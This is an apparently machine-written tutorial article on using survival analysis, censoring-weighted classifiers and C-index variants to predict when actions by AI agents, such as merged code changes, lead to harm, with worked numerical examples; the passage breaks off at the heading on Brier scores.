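# Survival models and language-model judges as predictors of when AI actions cause harm

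## What it means to predict when an AI action will cause harm

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that models how long it takes for an event to happen. Statisticians, medical researchers and reliability engineers developed most of its methods. Early work studied human death, but the event can also be a customer cancelling a subscription or a coma patient waking up (Chen, 2024, *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes*).

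The event being predicted is harm caused by an AI system's action. A *harm evaluator* is a model that estimates the probability that an action will cause harm, before anyone knows the outcome. Some harm evaluators estimate only the probability of harm within a single time limit. Survival models estimate it for every time limit, and they can be trained on records that end before anyone knows whether harm will occur.

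### A code change and its record

A hypothetical company lets an AI agent change the code of its live service. Most changes do no damage, but some lead to an incident, such as an outage or a batch of wrong invoices, possibly weeks later. The *action* is one change merged into the live code. The *event* is an incident that engineers trace to that change. The company wants to know the chance of such an incident within 90 days, which is the *horizon*.

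*Time zero* is the moment we start counting the time to harm, usually the moment of the action. In the example, it is the merge. Each change has its own time zero, so "day 10" falls on different dates for different changes. If the company started counting when the agent wrote the code, a change that waited two weeks for review would appear to have survived two weeks in which it could not have caused harm.

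Suppose the company exports its records on 30 June, and a change merged on 10 June has had no incident by then. The record gives only a lower bound of 20 days on the time to harm, because observation ended before anyone saw harm. This is called *right-censoring*. It is called *administrative censoring* when the export date is the only reason observation ended. Records can also end early for other reasons, such as a team switching off its monitoring.

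For each action, a survival dataset therefore needs the inputs available at time zero, the number of days observed, and a yes-or-no label for whether harm ended the observation.

### The survival function and the hazard

Write $T$ for the time to harm. The *survival function* is the probability that no harm has occurred by time $t$:

$$S(t) = P(T > t).$$

It starts at 1 and can only fall. The company's question about 90 days has the answer $1 - S(90)$.

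Two other functions carry the same information. The *density* $f(t) = -\frac{d}{dt}S(t)$ describes how the probability of harm spreads over time, as seen from time zero. The *hazard* $h(t)$ is the risk of harm at a given moment among actions that have caused none so far. In continuous time,

$$h(t) = \frac{f(t)}{S(t)}, \qquad S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t h(u)\,du\right).$$

The integral is the *cumulative hazard*. *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (Wang, Li and Reddy, 2017) points out that a hazard in continuous time is a rate, not a probability. A constant hazard of 0.01 per day gives $S(90) = e^{-0.9}$, or about 0.41. The same hazard is 3.65 per year, and a probability cannot exceed 1.

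Many records come in whole days, weeks or steps, and there the mathematics is simpler. The hazard in period $j$ is the probability of harm in that period given none earlier, so it cannot exceed 1. To get through three periods without harm, an action must get through each in turn:

$$h[j] = P(T = j \mid T \ge j), \qquad S[j] = \prod_{m=1}^{j}\bigl(1 - h[m]\bigr).$$

With weekly hazards of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, the probability of three weeks without harm is $0.90 \times 0.95 \times 0.98$, or about 0.84. The probability that harm falls in the second week is $0.90 \times 0.05 = 0.045$. This is slightly below the second week's hazard because a tenth of the actions caused harm in the first week.

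### A Kaplan-Meier estimate by hand

The Kaplan-Meier estimator, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier described in 1958, applies this product to real records. At each time a harm occurred, it estimates the hazard as the number of harms divided by the number of actions *at risk*, meaning those still under observation that had not yet caused harm. Here are eight invented changes, in order of days observed.

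| Change | Merged | Days observed | End of record | At risk | Estimate of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 March | 12 | incident | 8 | 7/8 = 0.875 |
| B | 10 June | 20 | export on 30 June | – | 0.875 |
| C | 1 April | 30 | incident | 6 | 0.875 × 5/6 = 0.729 |
| D | 21 March | 45 | incident | 5 | 0.729 × 4/5 = 0.583 |
| E | 10 April | 51 | monitoring switched off | – | 0.583 |
| F | 12 February | 70 | incident | 3 | 0.583 × 2/3 = 0.389 |
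| G | 22 March | 100 | export on 30 June | – | 0.389 |
| H | 1 March | 121 | export on 30 June | – | 0.389 |

The method counts an unfinished record, such as change B, for as long as it lasted. Change B is among the eight changes at risk on day 12. It leaves on day 20 without an incident, so the estimate does not fall that day, but only six changes remain in the denominator on day 30.

The estimated probability of an incident within 90 days is $1 - 0.389$, or 61%. Yes-or-no labels for a fixed horizon make this probability hard to estimate, because counting B and E as harmless would give 4 in 8, or 50%, and dropping them would give 4 in 6, or 67%.

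An estimate from eight records is rough. By day 70 only three changes are at risk, so the single incident in F lowers the curve by a third, and there is no information after day 121. The estimate also assumes that changes that leave observation face the same later risk as those that stay. If the team switched off monitoring for change E because the service was misbehaving and due for replacement, the curve overstates the chance of avoiding harm. This would be an example of *dependent censoring*, which is censoring that is still related to the time to harm after accounting for the model's inputs.

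The Kaplan-Meier estimator uses no features of individual changes, so it gives every change the same survival curve. This curve provides a base rate, which a harm evaluator has to improve on by distinguishing risky changes from safe ones.

### Days, turns, steps and samples

Survival analysis can measure time on scales other than calendar time. Studies of AI systems use at least four time scales, and most of the events they study are less serious than harm.

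*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) is the closest real counterpart to the invented company, and it measures time in days. It tracks the lines of code added to open-source projects by 2,794 merged changes, some written by AI agents and some by people. Time zero is the merge, the event is the first later edit or deletion of a line, and observation ends on 31 December 2025. Every line was observed for at least five months.

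The natural unit of time in a conversation is the turn. In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) challenged a language model's initially correct answers up to eight times and counted the turns until the first wrong answer. A conversation still correct after the eighth challenge is right-censored. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) counted an agent's steps. In 84,540 runs of up to 20 steps, the agent could take a small immediate reward or keep waiting for a larger one. The event was taking the small reward.

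*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) measures time as the number of responses a model must generate to the same prompt before one is unsafe. If the responses are independent and each is unsafe with probability $p$, the hazard is $p$ at every sample. If $p$ is one in a million and the budget is ten samples, nearly every record is censored. The responses may not be independent, for instance when an attacker rewrites the prompt after each refusal, and the hazard then changes from one attempt to the next.

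What a hazard measures depends on whether it is expressed per request, per day or per agent step. Suppose a faulty change causes an incident on one request in a million. Its hazard per request is constant. Its hazard per day is 0.01 at 10,000 requests a day, and rises to 0.1 during a sale with ten times the traffic, even though the code has not changed. The hazard per day therefore reflects both how dangerous the change is and how much use it gets. A company needs that figure to staff its on-call rota, but it is a poor basis for comparing two faults in services with different traffic. Similarly, converting a hazard per agent step into a hazard per day requires knowing how many steps the agent takes per day.

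The interpretation of AI agents' success rates is disputed and easy to get wrong. The research organisation METR plots agents' success against the time a human needs for each task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard of failure per human-minute fits these data well. This would give each agent a half-life, measured in human working time rather than the agent's own. In 2026, Ord instead concluded that the hazard declines as a task goes on.

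*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that success curves of this kind cannot show whether the hazard falls within a task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, can produce the same curve as a hazard that falls within every task. Repeated runs of the same task provide the information needed to distinguish the two. For five leading models in METR's earlier data release, these runs are evidence against a constant or falling hazard, but only under assumptions that cannot be checked with the data. In the later release, the result depends on how the human times were obtained.

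The company could make the same mistake. Suppose half its changes have a weekly hazard of 20% and the other half have a weekly hazard of 1%. The average hazard in the first week is 10.5%. By the tenth week, most of the risky changes have already caused incidents, so the average among the remaining changes is 3.4%, even though each change's own hazard has stayed the same.

### What to settle before fitting a model

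The company must first decide what counts as harm. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents involving AI agents, with coding agents the largest group at 67. Only 72 of the 199 caused harm in the wild. Researchers demonstrated another 89 as attacks on shipped products, 28 come from vendors' own evaluations, and 10 are attack campaigns described in threat reports. A model trained on all 199 would therefore learn to predict something other than harm. Convenient substitutes for harm have the same weakness. Rahman and colleagues state that an edit does not imply a defect, and they classed only 35.6% of the commits that modified agent code as bug fixes. The sampling study by Davidov and colleagues uses an automatic audit function to label responses as unsafe, so its errors become errors in the event times.

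Someone then has to attribute the harm to the action, and the action to the AI. Both attributions are less reliable than a clean dataset makes them appear. Rahman and colleagues audited 325 merged changes that their source data credited to agents. The agent had made all the substantive edits in 67% of them, the agent and a human had both made some in 22%, and a human had made them all in 6%.

Linking an outcome to a particular change can be even harder. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a shift in a deployed agent's scores around a software release in April. The release may have taken time to have its full effect, an unlogged change may have reached production, or the population of interviews may have changed, and the changelog was not enough to distinguish these explanations. Parties may also disagree about the cause. *Epistemological Debt* (Ginac, 2026) describes as disputed Amazon's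 account of what caused its service incidents in 2025 and 2026, which followed a policy recommending AI coding agents. A rule written in advance, such as counting a change as the cause only if it is named in the post-incident review, at least makes the labels consistent.

Finally, the company has to decide when to stop monitoring. A single closing date for all changes is easy to defend because it doesn't depend on how any one change is behaving. Davidov and colleagues set each prompt's sampling limit from the prompt alone, before sampling begins, because a limit that depended on the outputs would make censoring depend on the event. For the same reason, the company should not stop monitoring a change just because it looks fine. It also needs a rule for *competing events*, which are outcomes, such as a rollback, after which the harm in question can no longer happen.

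### When harm occurs and when someone discovers it

The table gives the day the company opened each incident, but the harm may have begun earlier. Suppose change D started to corrupt invoices on day 5 and a customer complained on day 45. Dating the harm to day 5 raises the estimated probability of harm within 30 days from 27% to 40%, but lowers the 90-day estimate only from 61% to 60%. The choice of date therefore matters most when the horizon is short compared with the usual delay in discovery.

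Whether the event is the discovery of harm or its occurrence also changes what a censored record means. If the event is discovery, a change with no incident by 30 June has survived until then. But if it is occurrence, some of those changes have already done damage that nobody has noticed, so the censoring date is not a valid lower bound on their time to harm. This error affects recent changes most, because people have had the least time to find their faults.

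Often no one learns the exact day the harm began. If an audit on day 30 is clean and the next, on day 60, finds corrupted invoices, the harm began between the two audits. Wang and colleagues call this *interval censoring*. If the first audit finds the damage, we know only that the harm began by that date, which is called *left-censoring*. A model for right-censored data that treats the audit date as the event date predicts when auditors will find harm rather than when the harm begins.

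Explaining a failure takes further time after someone notices it. Ginac separates time to detection from time to diagnosis, and proposes, but has not yet tested, that heavy reliance on AI-written code lengthens time to diagnosis but not time to detection. The company's event is an incident traced to a change, so slow diagnosis would leave recent harms out of its records even if they were detected promptly. The safest practice is to store the dates of occurrence, detection and diagnosis, and to say which one the model predicts.

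### Kinds of model and what they output

Harm evaluators differ in what they output. *Reduction Techniques for Survival Analysis* (Piller, Orsini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that predict the whole distribution of event times from those that predict a single quantity, such as a probability or a ranking score.

The Cox model gives each action a risk score, which is combined with an estimate of the hazard shared by all actions to produce a survival curve. DeepSurv keeps this structure but computes the score with a neural network. A random survival forest averages the cumulative hazards from many decision trees and converts the average into a curve. Discrete-time hazard models output the probability of harm in each period, given that no harm occurred earlier, and the product formula above converts these probabilities into a curve. DeepHit, another neural network, outputs the probability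 that harm falls in each period, so its curve is calculated by adding probabilities instead of multiplying them.

A *survival head* is a small output layer that turns a neural network's representation of, for example, an agent's transcript into hazards or a survival curve. A language model can be prompted for one probability or for several, each with a different time limit. A *fixed-horizon classifier* trained to predict whether harm will occur within, say, 90 days outputs a probability for that horizon only.

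## Censoring bias in fixed-horizon harm classifiers and how weighting corrects it

A fixed-horizon classifier learns from yes-or-no labels, but an action whose record ends without harm on day 45 of a 90-day horizon has neither. As the eight changes in the previous section showed, counting such records as harmless makes the estimated risk too low, and dropping them makes it too high.

### Two shortcuts applied to 1,000 actions

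Suppose 1,000 actions have a true 90-day risk of 20% and a constant hazard. The company has followed half of them for 90 days and the other half, which it merged later, for only 45 days. Because the hazard is constant, the probability of no harm in the first 45 days is $\sqrt{0.8}$, or 0.894, so 10.6% of the actions cause harm by then.

| Actions | Harm by day 45 | Harm on days 46 to 90 | No harm seen |
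|---|---|---|---|
| 500 followed for 90 days | 53 | 47 | 400 |
| 500 followed for 45 days | 53 | unknown | 447 |

Counting the 447 unfinished records as harmless gives a risk of 153/1,000, or 15.3%. This is too low because about 47 of those actions will cause harm between days 46 and 90.

Dropping the 447 records gives 153/553, or 27.7%. This is too high because it includes the 53 recent actions that caused harm quickly but excludes the other recent actions.

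The company could also drop all 500 recent actions, including the 53 known harms. That leaves 100 harms in 500 actions, which is the correct 20%. This works here because the length of follow-up is unrelated to risk, and because the company can use the merge date to work out how long it could have followed each action, even one that caused harm early. However, it discards the most recent half of the data.

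### Damage to the ranking

If censoring lowered every predicted probability by the same factor, the ranking of actions would stay the same and a simple rescaling would correct the probabilities. The bias is worse when the classifier's inputs reveal how long each action was followed.

Suppose the 500 recent actions all came from a newly released agent and the 500 older ones from its predecessor, and the two agents are equally dangerous. If the company counts unfinished records as harmless, the measured harm rate is 20% for the old agent and 10.6% for the new one. A classifier that takes the agent's version as an input can then wrongly learn that the new agent is safer. The company might review the new agent's changes less closely as a result, although it has less experience with them.

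Dropping the unfinished records causes the opposite error. The new agent's only labelled actions are then its 53 harms, so the classifier learns that the new agent always causes harm.

Reps, Rijnbeek and colleagues (2021) measured this kind of damage in medical data in *An empirical analysis of dealing with patients who are lost to follow-up*. They predicted nausea within three years for 86,360 patients treated for depression. Many records were incomplete, so they first used a model to fill in the missing outcomes. They then cut short the follow-up of some patients in the training data and tested the resulting models on patients with complete follow-up. They measured ranking with the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random patient with the outcome a higher risk than a random patient without it.

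When follow-up was cut short for patients chosen at random, the way a classifier handled unfinished records hardly affected its ranking until most patients had lost follow-up. When follow-up was cut short for the sickest half, the AUROC was 0.677 for a classifier that counted unfinished records as event-free and 0.607 for one that dropped them but kept early events. A Cox model reached 0.681. The classifier that dropped unfinished records had the highest AUROC of the three on its own training data, 0.837, so a company that evaluated it on data with the same gaps would have thought it the best.

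Counting unfinished records as event-free made the ranking only slightly worse in this simulation. But the AUROC averages over all pairs of patients, including the many pairs with equally long follow-up, so it can stay high even when a model badly misestimates one group's risk relative to another's. The company's decision about the new agent depends on that comparison.

### Deriving the weights

Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting, or IPCW, trains the classifier only on records with a known outcome, but counts some of them more heavily to make up for those that are missing. Write $C$ for the time at which observation of an action would end if it caused no harm, and

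$$G(t) = P(C \ge t)$$

for the probability that observation lasts at least until $t$. In the example, $G$ is 1 up to day 45 and 0.5 from day 46 to day 90.

Consider an action that causes harm at time $t$, before the horizon $\tau$. The company sees the harm only if it is still observing the action at $t$, which has probability $G(t)$. If the action gets the weight $1/G(t)$ when the company sees the harm, and zero otherwise, its average weight is

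$$G(t)\cdot\frac{1}{G(t)} + \bigl(1-G(t)\bigr)\cdot 0 = 1.$$

The same argument applies to an action that is harmless up to the horizon. The company learns this with probability $G(\tau)$, so the weight is $1/G(\tau)$. Every action then counts once on average, whatever its outcome. The full rule is:

$$w_i = \begin{cases} 1/G(T_i) & \text{harm observed at } T_i \le \tau \\ 1/G(\tau) & \text{observed without harm up to } \tau \\ 0 & \text{observation ended earlier, without harm.} \end{cases}$$

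In the example, the 106 harms in the first 45 days have weight 1, because the company would have seen them in either half of the data. The 47 later harms and the 400 harm-free records have weight 2, because the company followed only half of all such actions long enough. The weighted number of harms is $106 + 2 \times 47 = 200$. All the weights add up to 1,000, so the estimated risk is 20%. Its standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.8 if the company used only the 500 actions with full follow-up.

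To train a classifier, one multiplies each record's contribution to the loss by its weight. For a model that predicts probability $p_i$ for an action with label $y_i$, the usual log loss becomes

$$-\sum_i w_i\bigl[y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr].$$

Piller and colleagues describe a three-step procedure: estimate $G$ on the training data, compute the weights, and train an ordinary binary classifier with them. The only technical requirement is that the training software accepts a weight for each record.

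The company rarely knows $G$ in advance, but it can estimate it with the Kaplan-Meier method by swapping the roles of harm and censoring. Among the eight changes in the previous section's table, change B left observation on day 20, when seven changes were at risk, so $G$ falls to 6/7. Change E left on day 51, when four were at risk, so $G$ falls to $6/7 \times 3/4$, or 0.643. The harm on day 12 therefore has weight 1, those on days 30 and 45 have weight 1.17 each, and the one on day 70 has weight 1.56. The weights add up to 4.89, and dividing by eight changes gives 61%, which is also the Kaplan-Meier estimate of the 90-day risk. Overgaard (2024), in *A comparison of Kaplan–Meier-based inverse probability of censoring weighted regression methods*, notes that the weighted and Kaplan-Meier estimates agree in general.

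### Weighted classifiers on health records

The main tests of weighted classifiers come from medicine, and it is unclear how much weighting would help with AI actions. In *Data mining for censored time-to-event data*, Bandyopadhyay, Wolfson and colleagues (2014) used insurance and clinic records from 172,571 patients without diabetes in the American Midwest to predict the risk of a heart attack, stroke or related procedure within five years. For 71% of the patients, the records were too short to show whether an event occurred in that time.

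Their classifiers were Bayesian networks, which represent the dependencies between risk factors as a graph. They trained one simple network and one that averaged models of different complexity. They built two versions of each, one that dropped patients whose records ended early without an event and one that used IPCW. The table gives results for 43,143 patients kept out of training. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of this group's five-year risk was 2.61%. The C-index is the share of comparable pairs in which the patient with the earlier event had the higher predicted risk.

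| Model | Average predicted risk | C-index |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, unfinished records dropped | 5.60% | 0.837 |
| Simple network, weighted | 2.67% | 0.843 |
| Averaged network, unfinished records dropped | 5.34% | 0.843 |
| Averaged network, weighted | 2.45% | 0.849 |
| Cox model | 2.12% | 0.839 |

Dropping the unfinished records doubled the predicted risk. Weighting removed nearly all of this error but improved the ranking only slightly. The biased version even scored better on net reclassification improvement, one of the study's measures, which counts how often a model moves patients into a more fitting risk category than a reference model (here, the Cox model) does. The simple network scored 10.9% without weights and 8.2% with them, because exaggerating everyone's risk raises the score for each patient who later has an event.

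The same research group then applied IPCW to Bayesian networks, decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods and generalised additive models in *Adapting machine learning techniques to censored time-to-event health record data* (Vock, Wolfson and colleagues, 2016). They again predicted five-year cardiovascular risk from the records of a large Midwestern health system. They compared weighting with three shortcuts: dropping unfinished records, counting them as event-free, and splitting each into two records, one with the event and one without. The weighted models were better calibrated than those using any of the shortcuts. According to Reps and colleagues, the methods in that study ranked patients about equally well.

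*Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (2020), a much larger study, confirms that a model can rank patients well and still have this bias. It compared 19 prediction techniques on 3.6 million patients in England. All had C-indices of about 0.87, but the models that treated censored patients as event-free substantially underestimated cardiovascular risk. A company that trains a harm classifier should therefore compare the classifier's average prediction with a Kaplan-Meier estimate for the same actions. This check takes minutes and would have identified every biased model in the table above.

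### What the weights assume

Like the Kaplan-Meier estimate, weighting assumes that actions that leave observation face the same later risk as those that stay. But weighting needs this to hold only among actions with the same values of the inputs used to estimate $G$. It cannot correct for dependent censoring, such as when a team switches off monitoring for changes it already distrusts.

$G$ can account for differences in follow-up that depend on recorded inputs. For example, if the payments team monitors its changes for longer than the internal tools team, the company can estimate $G$ separately for each team, which is the approach Overgaard studies. With many inputs, it can fit a model of the time to censoring, as *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences* (2026) does with a Cox model. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival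 Models* (2025) points out that the censoring model may have the wrong form and that unrecorded factors may still link censoring to the event.

An error in $G$ directly biases the estimated risk. If the true value at some time is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.625, each harm at that time counts as 0.8 of a harm on average. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) derives this bias for a group that a model has selected as low-risk, and shows that it comes only from errors in $G$ for group members who have early events. If the company lets low-risk changes skip review, its estimate of $G$ therefore has to be accurate for those changes in particular, which good average accuracy doesn't guarantee.

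### When no weight exists

IPCW also requires $G$ to be above zero up to the horizon for every kind of action the classifier can distinguish. The new agent violates this condition, since none of its actions has 90 days of follow-up. A single $G$ for both agents still gives the correct overall risk of 20%, but the new agent contributes its 53 harms and no harm-free records to the weighted training data. A classifier with the agent's version as an input would therefore predict a risk of 100% for the new agent and 15.5% for the old one. Estimating $G$ separately for each agent does not help, because $G(90)$ is zero for the new agent and it has no records with 90 days of follow-up to weight.

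Kvamme and Borgan (2019) describe the general problem in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*. When data collection stops on a fixed date, an action's start date determines how long its follow-up can be. If the start date can be inferred from the inputs, an accurate estimate of $G$ is 1 up to that limit and 0 afterwards, and weighting is equivalent to dropping the unfinished records. Even if the inputs don't include the date, a combination of other variables may identify it. For an AI agent, the model version would often be enough, and so might a logging format or library that the company recently introduced.

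The company could wait until the new agent's actions have 90 days of follow-up. It could also shorten the horizon to 45 days, where every record is complete and both agents correctly show a risk of 10.6%. Or it could remove from the inputs everything that reveals the agent's version. This in effect assumes that the new agent's later risk resembles the old agent's, which the company may have wanted the classifier to check.

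The same limit applies to the whole dataset. The table of eight changes ends on day 121, so weighting cannot extend it to a 180-day horizon. Extending it that far requires a model that assumes a shape for the hazard.

### Large weights and lost information

A value of $G$ just above zero causes a milder version of this problem. If only 2% of actions stay under observation for 90 days, every harm-free record has a weight of 50, and one late harm counts as 50 harms. The estimate may be correct on average, but a handful of records can change it a great deal.

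The usual remedy is to cap the weights. *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences* sets a floor of 0.02 for $G$, which limits weights to 50. Kvamme and Borgan give a limit of 100 as an example, so that no individual represents more than 100 individuals. A cap makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias. In the 1,000-action example, a cap of 1.5 would raise the estimated risk from 20% to 22.7%. A cap of 1 would raise it to 27.7%, the same estimate as dropping the unfinished records and using no weights. Capping therefore brings back part of the bias from dropping those records, and a company that does it should report how much the average prediction changes.

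IPCW also wastes information. An action that was harmless for 89 days before its record ended gets a weight of zero, just like one whose record ended on day 1. *Nonparametric Regression Discontinuity Designs with Survival Outcomes* (2026) warns that discarding such records can significantly reduce statistical power, and recommends plotting event and censoring times to see how much of the data is affected. Survival models use all 89 days, which is a reason to prefer them when harms are rare and many records are short.

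### Fixed and time-varying weights

A classifier needs weights for only one horizon. A company that wants a whole survival curve, for example to check classifiers with several horizons, also has to decide how to use the weights to build the curve. *Weighting Scheme and Construction in IPCW Survival Estimation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares six ways of doing this in simulations with a known true $G$, so the differences came only from how each method used the weights.

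A *fixed weight* is $1/G$ at the time of an action's own harm, and it stays the same for the whole curve. With *time-varying weights*, every action still under observation at time $t$ gets the weight $1/G(t)$, which grows as $t$ increases. The method that did best overall puts time-varying weights into both parts of the Kaplan-Meier fraction:

$$\hat h(t) = \frac{\sum_{\text{harms at } t} 1/G(t \mid x_i)}{\sum_{\text{at risk at } t} 1/G(t \mid x_i)},$$

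where $x_i$ stands for the inputs of action $i$. If $G$ is the same for all actions, the weights cancel and the ordinary Kaplan-Meier estimate remains. The weights therefore matter only when follow-up depends on the inputs.

In the hardest simulation, each dataset had 100 records, about 27% of which ended in an event, and the true survival probability at the last evaluation time was 0.317. The typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.12 for the weighted Kaplan-Meier method, 0.39 for the standard method with fixed weights, and 0.16 for the ordinary Kaplan-Meier estimate, which ignored the effect of the inputs on censoring. Fixed weights were therefore worse than no weights in a small dataset. With 5,000 records, their error fell to about 0.04, while the unweighted estimate still had an error of 0.13 because more data do not remove its bias. These figures do not directly measure the error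 of a weighted classifier, which also uses fixed weights for harms but balances them against weighted harm-free records.

Two of the six methods build the curve from observed harms alone, and they fail when follow-up has a fixed end. In the simulation with a fixed end, their estimates settled at 0.09 and 0.12 instead of 0.317, regardless of the number of records. In the example of 1,000 actions, there are 94 weighted harms after day 45. Dividing them by all 1,000 actions gives a 45-day survival probability of 9%, and dividing them by the 200 weighted harms gives 47%. The true value is 89%. Both estimates are too low because they leave out the actions that do not cause harm before day 90, which are most of the actions that survive day 45.

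Chen and colleagues also applied the six methods to records of 1,164 women with HIV. One method, a simple average with time-varying weights, produced an impossible survival curve that rose back to 0.975 after nearly eight years. The weighted Kaplan-Meier curve stayed valid. Capping the weights generally changed the estimates less for methods with time-varying weights than for those with fixed weights.

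### Pseudo-observations

Another way to handle unfinished records is to replace every yes-or-no label with a number, called a *pseudo-observation*, that measures how much one record contributes to the Kaplan-Meier estimate. Write $\hat F(\tau)$ for the estimated probability of harm by the horizon using all $n$ records, and $\hat F^{(-i)}(\tau)$ for the estimate without record $i$. The pseudo-observation is

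$$\hat\theta_i = n\hat F(\tau) - (n-1)\hat F^{(-i)}(\tau).$$

For the eight changes and a 90-day horizon, change B, which left observation on day 20, gets 0.56. Change A, with an incident on day 12, gets exactly 1. Change F, with an incident on day 70, gets 1.49, and change H, which was harmless for 121 days, gets −0.31. Individual values can fall outside the 0-to-1 range of a probability, but their average is again 61%. Because the values are not yes-or-no labels, the company would train a regression model on them instead of a classifier. Unlike IPCW, this method assigns a target value to each unfinished record.

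Overgaard compared pseudo-observations with two forms of weighting and found that none of the three always has the lowest variance in large samples. Weighting whole records does comparatively well when most censoring happens early. Pseudo-observations seemed to have the best chance of a low variance overall, though Overgaard calls the basis for this judgement vague.

The standard theory of pseudo-observations assumes that censoring is unrelated to both the inputs and the time to harm, which is a stronger assumption than Cox regression makes. *Estimating conditional Mann-Whitney effects using pseudo-observation-based regression* (2026) describes a way to relax this assumption when the inputs that affect censoring take a limited number of values. For example, the company could calculate the pseudo-observations separately for each team, but not for the new agent, because that agent's Kaplan-Meier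 curve ends on day 45.

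## How a predicted survival curve is scored

The medical studies in the previous section showed that a good ranking does not guarantee correct probabilities. Researchers therefore measure *discrimination* and *calibration* separately. Discrimination is how well predictions rank actions from riskier to safer, and calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Some scores combine the two.

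### Three versions of the C-index

The C-index, which the previous section introduced, is the share of comparable pairs that a model ranks correctly. A pair is comparable if the shorter of its two records ended in harm. Harrell's version, the most common, is

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j} d_i\,\mathbf 1(t_i<t_j)\,\mathbf 1(r_i>r_j)}{\sum_{i,j} d_i\,\mathbf 1(t_i<t_j)},$$

where $t_i$ is the number of days observed, $d_i$ is 1 if the record ended in harm and 0 otherwise, and $r_i$ is the predicted risk. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

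The eight changes in the first section's table form 28 pairs, of which 18 are comparable. The pair B and C is not comparable, because observation of B ended on day 20, before the incident in C on day 30. Suppose a model ranks every change correctly except F, which it rates as the safest even though F had an incident on day 70. The model ranks F incorrectly against G and H, so its C-index is 16/18, or 0.889.

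Censoring removes more of the pairs in which the first harm comes late, so Harrell's version gives early harms too much influence. Uno's version corrects this by weighting each pair by $1/G(t_i)^2$, where $G(t_i)$ is the probability from the previous section that observation lasts at least until $t_i$. $G$ is squared because both actions must still be under observation at $t_i$. The two pairs that the model got wrong now have a weight of 2.42 each, and its C-index falls to 0.80. Uno's version also ignores harms after a chosen cut-off time, because the weights for late harms can become very large.

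Both versions need a single risk for each action, but if two survival curves cross, the action that is riskier at day 10 may be safer at day 90. Antolini's version compares the two curves at the time of the earlier harm. If action $i$ caused that harm, the pair counts as correct when $S(t_i \mid x_i) < S(t_i \mid x_j)$. This version does not correct for censoring.

Even the same version of the C-index can give different results in different software, as *The C-index Multiverse* (Sierra, McLean and colleagues, 2026) showed for packages in R and Python. One cause is that some packages give half credit when two actions have the same predicted risk and others give none, which changes the C-index by 0.05 if a tenth of comparable pairs are tied. This could matter for language models that answer in round percentages. Packages also differ in how they estimate $G$. In a simulation with dependent censoring,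 *The C-index illusion* (da Silva and Alvares, 2026) found that one library overstated Uno's C-index by 0.135 and another by 0.066.

### The same ranking with ten times the risk

Suppose the company's changes fall into three groups of equal size, and its policy is to block any change with a 90-day risk above 5%. One model predicts the true risks, and another predicts risks ten times as high.

| Group | True risk, predicted by the first model | Prediction of the second model |
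|---|---|---|
| Text edits | 0.4%, allowed | 4%, allowed |
| New features | 2%, allowed | 20%, blocked |
| Billing changes | 8%, blocked | 80%, blocked |

The two models have the same C-index because they put the changes in the same order. But the first blocks a third of all changes and the second blocks two thirds. Another model that divided every risk by ten would also have the same C-index, but it would block nothing, because its prediction for billing changes would be 0.8%.

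The C-index is enough if the company only needs to rank changes, for example to choose the 50 riskiest each week for review. But applying a fixed threshold requires correct probabilities. Researchers often overlook this distinction. In *Position: Stop Chasing the C-index* (2026), Lillelund, Qi and colleagues reviewed 92 survival papers from 2023 to 2025 and judged that about 72% relied on measures that did not match their stated aims.

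### Why the C-index can favour a wrong model

A score is *proper* if no prediction scores better on average than the true risk. Blanche, Kattan and Gerds (2018), in *The c-index is not proper for the evaluation of t-year predicted risks*, proved that the C-index is not proper for risk at a fixed horizon. It depends on which action caused harm first, not just on whether each action caused harm by the horizon.

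Suppose "fast" changes have a 20% risk of an incident, always in the first five days, and "slow" changes have a 22% risk, always between days 60 and 90. Slow changes are therefore riskier over 90 days. In a pair with one change of each kind, the fast change causes harm first with probability 0.20. The slow change causes harm first only if the fast one causes none, which has probability $0.22 \times 0.80 = 0.176$. Among these mixed pairs, correctly ranking the slow change as riskier gives a C-index of 0.176/0.376, or 47%, while the wrong ranking gives 53%.

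The AUROC at the horizon does not have this problem. It compares only actions that caused harm by day 90 with actions that did not, and here the true ranking scores 53%. Blanche and colleagues proved that this measure is proper and recommend it for fixed horizons. In their example, every individual has the same true risk at the horizon, so the true risk has a C-index of 50%, but a wrong Cox model reaches 61.9%. The C-index is safe to use if the order of the hazards never changes over time, as when the true hazards are proportional, but users can rarely be sure of this.

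Antolini's version has a similar fault when it is used to score whole curves. When a slow change causes harm on day 60, its true survival curve is still close to 1, while the fast change's curve is already down to 0.80. Antolini's index counts this pair as an error, although both curves are correct. It counts only 57% of the mixed pairs as correct for the true curves, but all of them for a false model whose slow curve drops below 0.80 just before day 60.

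*Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example, in which two groups' events occur in alternating periods. The true curves scored 0.541 on Antolini's index, while false ones scored 0.749.

According to *A Proper Concordance Index for Time-Varying Risk* (Gandy and Matcham, 2023), the index becomes proper if it compares hazards instead of survival probabilities at the time of the earlier harm. In 100 simulated datasets, the true model scored highest or tied for highest 98 times with the hazard version and never with Antolini's version. But the hazard version still only measures ranking, so it is not sensitive to the size of the risk. A false model that made one group's hazard ten times too high for the later part of follow-up always tied with the true model.

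### Brier score and integrated Brier score

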